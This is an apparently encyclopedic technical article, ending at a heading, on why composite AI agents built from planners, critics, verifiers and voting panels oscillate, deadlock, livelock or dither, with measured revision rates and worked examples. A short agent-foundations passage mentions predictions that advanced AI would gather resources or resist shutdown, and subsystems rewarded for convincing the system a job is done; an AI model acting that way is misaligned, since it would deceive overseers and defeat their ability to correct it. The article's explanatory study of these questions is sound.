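# Oscillation and deadlock in AI agents built from planners, critics and voting components

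## How agents are built from several components, and the ways they can fail to settle

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running code, until it finishes a task or something stops it. Many are *composite agents*, whose actions result from several components that propose, criticise, verify or vote. For example, one component may draft a plan, another may look for faults in it, and a third may approve or reject it. The components are often the same model under different instructions. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, treats the prompt as what defines a component, and the model behind it as interchangeable in principle.

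Developers split agents up largely because models are poor judges of their own work. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that agents tended to praise their own output even when a human could see it was mediocre. A separate grader was also lenient at first, but the company's engineer found it far easier to tune one to be sceptical than to make a model critical of its own work.

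When an agent is split into components, they may disagree, and nothing guarantees that the disagreement will end. The agent may reverse itself, vote in circles, or loop until its budget runs out. Whether it does so is partly a question of engineering and partly one of rational choice, since an agent that never settles may have no consistent preferences to settle on.

### Four common designs

The simplest composite agent pairs a *planner*, which proposes a plan or an answer, with a *critic*, which comments on the proposal and can send it back. The planner then writes a new draft with those comments in its prompt. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* named this pattern "evaluator-optimizer" in December 2024. The loop ends when the draft reaches a quality threshold or the number of rounds reaches a maximum, and Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends setting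 both limits in advance.

The coding agent in Anthropic's engineering post has two such loops, one after the other. A first component expands a short request into a specification, and a generator then builds the program one feature at a time. In the first loop, before each feature is built, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, an evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. One of these agreements had 27 criteria. In the second loop, the generator writes the code, and the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and grades it. If the grade on any criterion is below the threshold, the work goes back to the generator. In related experiments with web page design, scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from a middle round to the last one.

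Unlike a critic, a *verifier* returns a verdict of accept or reject. *Ax-Prover* (2025) is a system that writes mathematical proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Its verifier compiles the proof, accepts it if there are no serious errors and no placeholders for missing steps, and never edits anything.

Many systems combine the two roles. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop that solved five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model writes a solution and improves it once. A verifier then checks it step by step and labels each problem as a critical error or a gap in justification. An optional pass removes mistaken complaints, the model revises the solution, and the verifier checks it again. The pipeline accepts a solution after five clean checks. *Towards Robust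 Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which includes a rerun of the pipeline, reports that an attempt ends without a solution after ten failed checks in a row and that no attempt goes beyond thirty rounds.

Rethlas, a proof-writing agent described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), has a stricter exit condition. Its loop repeats until the verifier reports zero critical errors and zero gaps. The verifier starts afresh each time and cannot see the reasoning that produced the proof. On one hard problem about matroids (abstract structures that generalise linear independence), three runs produced drafts, but none passed. A strict exit condition keeps bad proofs out but doesn't guarantee that the loop will ever meet it.

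A voting panel works differently, because its members need not talk to each other. In an *ensemble*, a voting rule combines the outputs of several models or samples. Every member answers the same question, ordinary code counts the answers, and the process ends. The designer chooses the *quota*, the number of component approvals needed to adopt a proposal, and may give one component a *veto*, the power to block a proposal alone. Some panels deliberate before the count. In an example from *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), two models separately judge whether a patient's notes support a diagnosis such as sepsis, then exchange verdicts and reasons repeatedly until they agree or reach a limit on rounds.

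The last design puts a manager over workers. Weber distinguishes two versions. In the orchestrator-worker version, a central component splits the task, writes the workers' prompts and assigns the pieces. In the planner-executor version, the workers also send back feedback, and the manager revises the plan and delegates again until it gets the intended result. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, has a manager that plans and assigns work but does no mathematics, workers that submit claims with proofs, and a verifier that alone decides which claims count as true. The software enforces this division by limiting the tools each role can use. Danus succeeds when the original problem statement enters its store of verified facts.

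Other managed systems let a model decide when to stop. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post from the software company Cursor, Lin describes planners that create tasks, workers that complete them, and a judge that decides after each cycle whether to continue. Weber classifies the number of model calls per task in current coding agents as open and unbounded.

Two systems with the same message paths between components can still behave quite differently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks designers to specify, besides those paths, who has authority over each decision or which rule combines the outputs, when the process ends, and what happens if a component keeps disagreeing. Most of the failures described below come from how designers answer those questions or from leaving them unanswered.

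### Three plans and three critics

Suppose a coding agent is asked to speed up the search page of an online shop. Its planner proposes three plans. Plan A keeps recent search results in memory and reuses them. Plan B rebuilds the database index in stages, with a test after each stage. Plan C shows fewer results per page.

Three critics review the plans, each told to judge by one standard: speed, safety (how unlikely the change is to break something or show a wrong price) or simplicity. Plan A is the fastest but may show stale prices. Plan B is the safest but the most complicated. Plan C is trivial to build but gains the least speed.

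| Critic | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Simplicity | C | A | B |

Each critic's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, one is better than the other or the two are equally good. They are *transitive* if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for equally good ones. For a finite list of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The speed critic's utility function could be u(A) = 3, u(B) = 2, u(C) = 1.

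A *utility maximizer* is an agent whose choices can be described as maximizing the expected value of one such function, meaning its probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes. Completeness and transitivity are necessary for this but not sufficient, because choices between gambles must also meet other conditions.

When the three critics vote on pairs of plans, the speed and simplicity critics prefer A to B, the speed and safety critics prefer B to C, and the safety and simplicity critics prefer C to A. A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This pattern is called a *preference cycle*. It is the standard illustration of Condorcet's paradox, the eighteenth-century discovery that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter ranks the options consistently. No utility function fits the panel's majority preferences, because it would need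 u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

### Six conditions that come apart

A panel whose votes form a cycle can still settle on a plan. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the agent puts A against B, puts the winner against C, and then stops, A wins the first vote, C wins the second, and the agent builds C. The order of the votes decides the result, because whichever plan is left out of the first vote wins the second.

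*Oscillation* is repeated reversal between states or answers already visited, and it can occur without a vote or a cycle in any component's ranking. For example, suppose the simplicity critic is removed, the other two critics take turns reviewing, and the planner always switches to the latest reviewer's top-ranked plan. Because the safety critic prefers B to A and the speed critic prefers A to B, the plan alternates between them for as long as the reviews continue. This involves only two plans, whereas a preference cycle needs at least three.

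*Dithering* is switching between goals or plans so often that none is finished. It differs from oscillation, because an agent that flips between plans A and B ten times on paper and then builds B has oscillated without dithering. An agent can also dither without ever returning to an earlier plan. For example, an agent fixing a shop's slow search page might start on A, drop it half-built when a new measurement favours B, move to C when the shop's traffic changes, and then switch to a fourth plan, leaving the page slow. Every switch may be reasonable on the latest evidence, and a single component with complete and transitive preferences could make all of them.

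In a *deadlock*, no component can proceed because each is waiting for or blocked by another. Disagreement can cause this. If each critic vetoes everything except its favourite, no plan passes and the planner has nothing left to submit. Critics that agree can also deadlock. Suppose all three favour B, but the safety critic is instructed to wait for speed measurements and the speed critic is instructed to run no code before safety clearance. Neither can proceed, and a vote would not help because they already agree on B.

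The early version of Cursor's system came close to this condition. Lin reports that the agents, all of equal rank, claimed tasks through a shared file with a lock that let only one write at a time. Agents held the lock too long, did not release it, or failed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

*Livelock* is continued activity by all components without progress towards the goal. When Cursor replaced the locks with a more robust scheme, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and Lin describes work churning for long periods without progress. An oscillation that never ends is a livelock, but livelock can also occur without any reversal. Anthropic warns of loops in which the evaluator keeps finding minor issues and the generator keeps tweaking long after quality has levelled off. In the shop, all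 the components might share the same goal, and all three critics might agree on plan C and on what good code looks like, while each new draft fixes one trivial complaint and attracts another without repeating an earlier draft.

A workflow that cannot deadlock can still livelock. In the sepsis example, the language the workflow is written in guarantees freedom from deadlock, meaning that from any point in a run, some continuation reaches the end. But the run may never take that continuation. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* makes clear that the limit on rounds comes from a counter the programmer adds. Even the counter cannot ensure that an individual model call finishes.

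*Incomplete preferences* leave some pairs of options neither ranked nor equally good. They arise in the shop if the agent counts one plan as better than another only when all three critics agree. The critics agree on no pair, so A, B and C are all unranked. To see that the plans are not tied, imagine A+, a version of A that is slightly faster, safer and simpler. All three critics rank A+ above A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B, but the safety critic still ranks B above A+.

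Such an agent can settle easily if it starts with A and changes plan only when all its components agree, in which case it builds A. Without that default, even the first plan needs unanimous consent, and the same disagreement can produce a deadlock. Whether gaps or cycles in a ranking harm the agent is a separate question. The usual test is the *money pump*, a sequence of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

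A *termination bound*, a fixed limit on rounds, time or cost, will end a loop whatever the components output, but the agent may not have settled by then. A small pilot study in *VReAct* (2026) shows the difference between settling and merely stopping at a limit. It used ten questions that each required chaining four facts. Two versions of an agent without verifiers hit a cap on steps or text in every run and answered none of the questions. A version with verifiers and no planner answered eight and declined the other two. With only ten questions and a small model, the study provides little evidence about accuracy.

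### Why it matters whether an agent is one thing

Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety research that studies what goals and rational choice mean for a machine that is part of the world it acts on. Researchers who make predictions about advanced AI often assume that a system is one coherent agent and reason from its goal to what it would do, concluding, for instance, that it would gather resources or resist shutdown. They often base this assumption on a *coherence argument*, which holds that an agent that is not a utility maximizer will accept avoidable losses. If a system's parts favor different outcomes, predictions based on a single goal have much less support.

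In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) trace the assumption that an agent is a single unit to the standard theories, which place the agent outside its environment and let it treat itself as an indivisible atom. Real agents are made of parts, which can work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant use the term *subsystem alignment* for the problem of building "one unified agent" whose subsystems don't fight it or each other.

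They give three reasons an agent's parts may end up in conflict. The first is subgoals. An agent building a house may delegate the stairs to a subsystem, and a subsystem that optimizes only the stairs may spoil the house. A subgoal that points back to the main goal would fix this, but such pointers are the second difficulty. A subsystem has to work on something smaller than the whole problem, and it is hard to reward it for doing its job without also rewarding it for merely convincing the rest of the system that the job is done. The third reason is search. An agent that searches a rich enough space of possible solutions may find one that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that nobody chose.

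The speed critic resembles the stairs-builder because it judges by only one of the things the shop's owner wants. But it hides nothing, so it is a mild case of the problem Demski and Garrabrant describe. They allow that subsystem alignment may not be very hard for parts that humans design entirely, and they worry more about parts that arise through search. The designs above are therefore weak evidence about hidden, adversarial subsystems, but much better evidence about whether good parts make a coherent whole.

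*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) discusses the thesis that rational agents might form irrational groups, and irrational agents rational ones. The shop is an example of the first case, since each of the three critics has a utility function but their majority has none. The paper's mathematics also lets one treat a corporation as a single agent at one level of description and as departments and employees at another, so an agent made of parts can still be coherent. In the shop, coherence depends on the rule that combines the critics. If the speed critic has sole authority, the agent ranks the three plans as consistently as that critic does, but it ignores safety and simplicity.

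## Oscillation when a plan is revised again and again after criticism

When a planner revises a draft in response to criticism, it may fix a fault or introduce one. If it keeps doing both, its answer can switch between right and wrong for as long as the loop runs. How often this happens depends on how likely each round is to correct a wrong answer and how likely it is to spoil a right one. Researchers have counted both kinds of change in several systems.

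### A model with two states

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats repeated revision as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The answer is either correct or incorrect, and each round consists of a check and a rewrite. A round turns an incorrect answer into a correct one with probability p_IC, and a correct answer into an incorrect one with probability p_CI. Both probabilities are constant for a given problem. They describe the round as a whole, so there is no need to know separately how good the critic and the planner are.

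Let x(n) be the probability that the answer is correct after n rounds. An answer that is correct after the next round either was correct and survived, or was incorrect and got repaired:

x(n+1) = (1 − p_CI)·x(n) + p_IC·(1 − x(n))

This probability stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens when p_CI·x = p_IC·(1 − x). Solving for x gives the long-run share of correct answers:

x* = p_IC / (p_IC + p_CI)

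Subtracting x* from both sides of the first equation shows how fast the average gets there:

x(n) − x* = (1 − p_IC − p_CI)ⁿ · (x(0) − x*)

Each round multiplies the distance to x* by the convergence factor, 1 − p_IC − p_CI. The quality of the first draft affects the early rounds but not x*.

If the two probabilities add up to less than 1, the factor is positive and the average approaches x* from one side. If they add up to 1, the factor is zero and the chance of a correct answer is the same whatever the previous answer was, so revising is no different from starting again. If they add up to more than 1, the factor is negative and the average alternates above and below x*. This happens when the critic pushes for change so indiscriminately that the next answer is less likely to be correct after a correct answer than after an incorrect one.

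The table shows one case of each kind, starting from answers that are all wrong.

| Round | p_IC = 0.3, p_CI = 0.1 | p_IC = 0.8, p_CI = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Long run | 0.75 | 0.53 |

In both cases the average settles, but individual runs don't. In the long run, a share x* of the answers is correct, and each of these breaks with probability p_CI. The rest are incorrect, and each gets repaired with probability p_IC. The share of answers that flip in a round is therefore

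x*·p_CI + (1 − x*)·p_IC = 2·p_IC·p_CI / (p_IC + p_CI)

In the first case, 0.06/0.4, or 15%, of runs would change between right and wrong in each round, while a chart of average accuracy would stay flat at 75%. A typical run would hold a correct answer for ten rounds, lose it, and take a little over three rounds to find it again. In the second case, 75% of the answers flip in each round. The flipping eventually stops only if one of the two probabilities is zero.

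When a problem has a single correct answer, a run that goes from right to wrong and back to right has oscillated, because it has returned to an earlier answer. A run that switches back and forth between two wrong answers also oscillates, but the flip rate doesn't count those switches because it groups all wrong answers into one state.

### Repairs that undo one another

The flips in the two-state model happen by chance. A loop can also oscillate predictably if its critic checks one criterion at a time and each repair undoes the last. In the online shop example, plan A keeps search results in memory, and the planner has to decide for how long. Suppose the page is fast enough if results are kept for at least 60 seconds, and prices are fresh enough if results are kept for at most 90. Any setting from 60 to 90 seconds would satisfy both criteria. But suppose the planner raises the setting to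 300 seconds after a complaint about speed and lowers it to 10 after a complaint about stale prices. If the critic checks speed in one round and freshness in the next, the setting alternates between 300 and 10 seconds, even though every complaint is correct.

Smaller repairs would end this loop. A planner that changed the setting only as far as the complaint required would go from 10 to 60 and pass both checks. A critic that applied both criteria in every round could also end it by asking for a setting between 60 and 90. Neither remedy works when the criteria conflict. If fresh prices required at most 30 seconds, even the first planner would alternate between 60 and 30 until someone relaxed a criterion or decided which mattered more.

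Voting over several parallel runs can reduce the effect of chance flips, but it does little against this kind of cycle, because every run has the same one. Counting right and wrong answers would not reveal the cycle, because a plan that always fails one of the two criteria is incorrect in every round. The two-state model therefore records a persistent error and no flips.

Direct tests of this mechanism seem to be rare. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to give feedback that leads to correct programs. On a set of recent programming problems, one round of its criticism raised the share of programs that passed from 30.5% to 33.2%, but it also raised the share that ran out of time from 10.5% to 16.6%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the revised programs took longer to run because they were more comprehensive.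 A second critic that judged only speed might have asked for the additions to be removed, but the experiment had no such critic, so it shows a repair with a side effect and not a cycle.

### Measured rates of repair and damage

Comparing answers before and after one round is enough to estimate p_IC and p_CI. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports this comparison for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 100 logic puzzles. One revision corrected 27 of 41 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of 59 right ones, so p_IC was about 0.66 and p_CI about 0.20. The revision raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, close to the 76% it would reach in the long run if both rates stayed constant. At those rates, about 31% of the answers would still change in every later round.

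That projection may be too simple. In another sample of 100 puzzles of the same type, only 4 were solved in fewer than three steps, and most took three to five. If the chance of repair were a constant 66%, nearly nine in ten wrong answers would have been corrected within two steps. However, *MarkovScale* (2026), which uses the same two-state chain, reports transition rates stable enough to predict accuracy.

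The rates at which revision corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones also depend on which model helps and which revises. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes an experiment with 500 arithmetic problems in which Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, received worked solutions written by a Mistral model. With this help, Llama corrected 32 wrong answers and spoiled 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the roles were reversed, the Mistral model corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10. It therefore makes little sense to call a model a good or bad reviser in general, because the rates apply to a particular combination of models, instructions and problems.

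A critic can lower accuracy even when it corrects a much larger share of wrong answers than it spoils of right ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) attributes this to the base rate, since a model that is usually right has many correct answers to spoil and few errors to fix. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a round of revision corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 3% of its correct answers. Accuracy gains 2 percentage points from the corrections but loses 2.85 from the spoiled answers, a net drop of 0.85. In the two-state model, revision raises average accuracy only if the first draft's accuracy is below x*, which is about 93% in this example.

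Xie and colleagues found the same effect in programming experiments. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 77.8% of an easier set of problems at the first attempt. Up to five rounds of criticism from the same model repaired 3.8% of all the programs and broke 5.6%. Criticism from the stronger GPT-4o caused a larger net loss, repairing 4.3% and breaking 7.6%. On a much harder set, Qwen2.5-Coder started at 7.9%, so there were few correct programs to break, and the model's own criticism raised its score to 9.2%.

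These counts can also be used to check whether constant rates predict later rounds. On the harder set, one round of self-criticism repaired 2.3% of all programs and broke 1.8%, which gives p_IC ≈ 0.025 and p_CI ≈ 0.23. With these rates, the two-state model predicts that 9.3% of programs will be correct after five rounds, very close to the actual result.

The prediction is much less accurate for the critic that Xie and colleagues trained. They used reinforcement learning to reward the critic when the revised program passed its tests, and did not train the generator. One round with this critic repaired 4.7% of the programs and broke 0.85%, so training roughly doubled the chance of repair and halved the chance of damage. Constant rates would have raised the score to about 22% after five rounds, but it reached 16.2%. A likely reason is that early rounds fix the easier problems, and the harder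 ones that remain are less likely to be repaired. The loop also ends when the critic judges a program correct, so some wrong programs got no further criticism.

### What happens over many rounds

Liu and colleagues ran the longest loops, using an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from a much larger one. They tested it on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On nine of these, the most common answer from 128 attempts was wrong. They started 64 parallel runs of 80 rounds each on these nine problems. In every round, the model checked its solution and rewrote it, whatever the check found.

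The majority answer over the last ten rounds was correct for five of the nine problems. The share of correct runs quickly settled at a high level on two of these five, settled quickly on two others but with many runs still wrong, and was still rising slowly near the end on the last. When Liu and colleagues ended the loop based on the model's own verdicts, following Huang and Yang's exit conditions, the model solved only two of the nine.

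In one run, on a geometry problem with the answer 60, the model first gave 62, corrected it to 60, returned to 62 in a later round, and then corrected it to 60 again. The check before the second correction gave a nearly exact figure of about 70.91 for the minimum value the problem asked for, but wrongly ruled out any number of the required form, although 38 + 19√3 has that value.

The gain in this experiment therefore comes from the vote as much as from the revision. Correct runs all give the same answer and wrong runs give many different ones, so the most common answer can be right even when most runs are wrong. Oscillation is therefore harmless when the problem has a short answer and there is enough computing time. One of the hard problems took about 10 million tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. The method is harder to apply to an agent that has to build one version of a shop's search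 page.

Individual loops sometimes settle. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to revise 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference ten times each. They counted an abstract as approximately converged if two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of the text and altered the word count by less than 3%. All 50 met this standard, on average after two or three revisions. The average edit quickly shrank towards a floor of about 0.7% of the text, and Wu and colleagues saw no persistent oscillation.

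The experiment made settling easier by having no separate critic to find faults and by telling the model to leave a sentence unchanged if it was already optimal. Some abstracts still changed again after a revision that had left them unchanged. At the default level of randomness, 47 of the 50 went through at least one revision that changed nothing, but only 28 were unchanged in the tenth. The remaining edits were tiny. Because the measure compares each version only with the next, it does not show whether the model kept adding and removing the same comma or made new edits each time. With randomness set to zero, all 50 had at least one revision that changed nothing, and 46 were unchanged in the last revision.

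Questions with right and wrong answers have produced less stable results. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models up to five chances to review their earlier answers, using two sets of questions that each had an open-ended and a multiple-choice version. Accuracy on the open-ended questions rose in the first one or two rounds, then levelled off or fell. Those answers changed often, and changes from right to wrong became more common in later rounds. Multiple-choice answers rarely changed, so most first choices survived, whether right or wrong. In the two-state model, both probabilities were small for multiple-choice answers and larger for open-ended ones. A loop can therefore look stable simply because it hardly changes anything. Most of the models were small, the largest being Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none had a separate critic.

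In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had four small open models solve mathematics problems in eight parallel runs. In each of four rounds, the same model continued its solution, criticised it and corrected it. Corrections changed the answer most often in the early rounds. For some models and rounds, they spoiled more answers than they repaired. On one geometry problem, a run was right in the second and third rounds but wrong in the fourth, when the critic missed a new error.

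A vote over the eight runs still improved accuracy on most of the tests, because the harmful flips tended to be isolated. But more rounds did not reliably raise accuracy. On one set of competition problems, Ministral-8B scored 45% with two rounds, 35% with three, 42.5% with four and 40% with five. After the fourth round, the eight runs still gave at least two different answers to between 80% and 97% of questions, depending on the model.

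Some methods retain their repairs much better. *BiVerify* (2026) tracks each answer through several steps of mathematical self-correction. Of the 288 initially wrong answers that became right at some point, 261 were right at the end. Of these, 248 stayed right after their first repair, and 13 went wrong again before recovering. The other 27 repaired answers ended up wrong, and 16 answers that started out right became wrong and later recovered. Oscillation occurs in this system but is uncommon, affecting 56 answers in all.

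Loops that can reject a revision seem to oscillate less. *CyberCorrect* (2026) compares simple retrying with a controlled loop that can roll back a change. The measured oscillation rate was 14.5% for simple retrying and 3.6% for the controlled loop. The rate of overshoot, in which a correction makes things worse, fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

However, rolling back bad revisions does not make further rounds worthwhile. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tests up to three rounds of correction with two small models. Most of the improvement came in the first round. When the loop accepted a new answer only if it raised a quality score, later rounds added nothing. When the loop accepted every answer, one model kept improving, while the other peaked in the second round and did slightly worse in the third.

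### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Each acts as both planner and critic. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that in a simple model of this process, the expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round.

In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. It then looks at the answers of its neighbours, which may include its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. Suppose an agent's weights add up to 10, with 6 on the correct answer, so that its belief in that answer is 0.6. It sees five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three are correct, so the weight on the correct answer rises to 9 out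 of 15, which is still 0.6. In general, if an agent has total weight S and belief p, and its n neighbours have average belief p, its expected new belief is

(S·p + n·p) / (S + n) = p

A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can move towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average. The result requires that the neighbours' average belief equal the agent's own, which holds when the agents start identical and all see one another's answers. For agents that differ, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about a collective measure of belief.

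In this model of debate, the total weight grows every round, so new answers change an agent's belief less and less, and the belief approaches a fixed value. That value generally falls short of certainty, so an agent that picks its answers at random can keep changing them after its belief has settled, much as single runs keep flipping in the two-state model.

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a plain vote on the agents' first answers, using five agents and seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 76.9% for the vote, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single agent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level across debate rounds, as the theory predicts.

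Debate did much worse on arithmetic. The vote of the Qwen agents was right 99% of the time without debate, 76% after two rounds in which every agent saw all the others' answers, and 67% after five. Some loss is expected, because a vote works best when the voters make independent errors, and debate makes their errors more alike. But a single agent averaged 81%, so the fall was larger than a neutral process would explain. On medical questions, though, agents with different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, did slightly better with debate (84%) than with a vote alone (82%).

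To improve on a neutral process, debate needs something that favours correct answers. Choi and colleagues tried an idealised version in which an agent that reached the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate, which amounts to setting p_CI to zero. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, but the method requires knowing the correct answer in advance. A practical substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, reached 75.2%, still slightly below the plain vote.

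*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that confidence can play the same role. The expected belief in the correct answer rises over the debate if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often correct. This advantage disappears if confidence is unrelated to correctness.

### What outside feedback changes

External feedback, such as from running a program or compiling a proof, can supply the missing information. In the two-state model, it helps mainly by lowering p_CI, because the planner has no reason to rewrite an answer that has passed a reliable test. If p_CI is zero and p_IC is positive, the long-run share of correct answers is 1, the long-run flip rate is zero, and each run is repaired at most once. The Lean compiler in *Ax-Prover* comes close to this, as long as the statement it checks is the intended one.

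Xie and colleagues measured the difference on their harder set of programming problems. One round of self-criticism without test results repaired 2.3% of programs and broke 1.8%. When the model could base its criticism on unit test results, it repaired 3.9% and broke none. This is close to a best case, because programs also have to pass such tests to count as successful. Test results without criticism were less useful, repairing 2.4% and breaking 1.3%. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but the planner still has to work out what to change.

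In older experiments, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Instruct-of-Reflection*) had GPT-3.5 revise its answers to school mathematics problems over several rounds, with and without feedback from tools such as a code executor. Tool feedback led to fewer changes from right to wrong, but accuracy was unstable and sometimes fell in both conditions. Stability also depended heavily on the model. With tool feedback, 94.3% of GPT-4's iterations were stable, while 89% of those of the much smaller Llama 2 7B were unstable.

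The experiment also exposed a flaw in some earlier evaluations, which had used the known correct answers to select only wrong answers for revision. Accuracy rose in every round because this method left out the cases where revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one. An agent working on a new problem doesn't have the correct answers to guide its revisions.

Outside feedback can also cause oscillation if it is wrong. Many coding agents have to generate their own tests, and a faulty test can reject a correct program. *ExeCRE* (2026) finds that two existing methods that rely on generated feedback both often triggered corrections to programs that were already right. With one of them, accuracy stayed below that of the unrevised programs in every round. ExeCRE's method estimates how reliable the reference program behind each test is and discards the test if the estimate is below 0.95. This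 greatly reduced unnecessary corrections, and accuracy no longer dipped in the early rounds.

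## Dithering between plans, and what commitment costs

An agent that revises an answer before acting on it loses little more than time. Once the agent has begun to act, changing plans also leaves work half done, and an agent that changes plans often enough finishes nothing. The risk of dithering is greatest when two goals are almost equally urgent and each becomes more urgent while the agent attends to the other.

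### A worked example with a switching cost

Suppose an agent handles two queues in the online shop, failed payments and customer complaints. Each queue gains one item a minute. The agent clears three items a minute from the queue it is working on, so it could keep up with both if switching took no time. But each switch takes four minutes, because the agent has to load different records and work out where it left off.

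Both queues start with 60 items. The agent always serves the longer queue and stays where it is if they are tied. After one minute of work on payments, there are 58 payments and 61 complaints, so the agent switches. Switching takes four minutes, during which the queues grow to 62 and 65. After two minutes of work on complaints, there are 64 payments and 61 complaints, so the agent switches back. From then on, it alternates between two minutes of work and four minutes of switching. It spends two-thirds of its time switching, and the total backlog grows by 60 items an hour.

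A margin in favour of the current queue cures this. Suppose the agent leaves a queue only when the other is at least m items longer. Each minute of work changes the difference between the queues by three, and between two switches the difference has to go from m in one direction to m in the other. The agent therefore works for 2m/3 minutes at a time, and the share of its time that it spends working is

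(2m/3) / (2m/3 + 4) = m / (m + 6)

To keep up with two new items a minute, the agent has to work at least two-thirds of the time, which requires a margin of at least 12. The table gives figures for several margins, which apply while neither queue is empty. The agent without a margin switches at a difference of three, so its row uses m = 3.

| Margin | Work between switches | Share of time working | Change in backlog per hour | Time away from each queue |
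|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 min | 33% | +60 | 10 min |
| 12 | 8 min | 67% | 0 | 16 min |
| 24 | 16 min | 80% | −24 | 24 min |
| 48 | 32 min | 89% | −40 | 40 min |

The last column shows the downside of commitment. With a margin of 48, a failed payment that arrives just after the agent leaves must wait at least 40 minutes, however important it is. Raising the margin from 24 to 48 increases the share of time spent working by only nine percentage points.

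*Eureka* (2026), an agent system for scientific discovery, chooses between generic execution and a specialised "Macro-Agent" using hysteresis, which means that its choice depends on its current mode as well as its current inputs. The system has only a noisy estimate of how much the specialised mode would save. With a single threshold, small errors in that estimate could make it switch back and forth repeatedly, so the threshold for entering the specialised mode is higher than the one for leaving it. If the true saving stays constant and the estimate is always off by less than half the gap between the thresholds, the system can change mode at most once, because switching in both directions would require two estimates at least a full gap apart.

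### Intentions, and bold and cautious agents

In the queue example, comparing the two options took no effort and only switching carried a penalty. Often the comparison also takes substantial time or computation, which gives an agent a reason not to reconsider at all. Bratman (1987), a philosopher of action, built a theory of intention around this idea. In his theory, intentions are parts of partial plans, whose details the agent fills in later. Someone who intends to fly to London on Tuesday treats the trip as settled, works out how to reach the airport, and doesn't consider invitations to lunch at home that day. People have limited time to think, and they would get little done if they constantly reconsidered every decision.

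Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, turned this account into a design for artificial agents. A major role of plans in their design is to limit how much more the agent has to reason. A filter discards options that are incompatible with the agent's current plans before the agent weighs them, and an override lets some of these options through. The override has to take little computation, because a check as thorough as full deliberation would save nothing.

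How readily the override should let options through depends on the environment. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable world, both of which researchers could vary to test this. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version in which holes appear and vanish on a grid, and an agent scores by reaching one before it vanishes. *Bold* agents carry out a whole plan before reconsidering, while *cautious* agents reconsider at every opportunity.

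Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still sound. When the world changed fast, cautious agents did better, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had already disappeared and missed new ones nearby. The best degree of commitment therefore depends on how quickly plans go out of date and how long it takes to reconsider them.

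An agent can also keep its plan until something unexpected happens. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tests this with a language-model agent that works alongside a partner and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts the agent's beliefs. It earned comparable rewards while replanning far less often than agents that replanned every ten steps, after certain partner actions, or on the advice of a separate language model.

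### Buridan's principle

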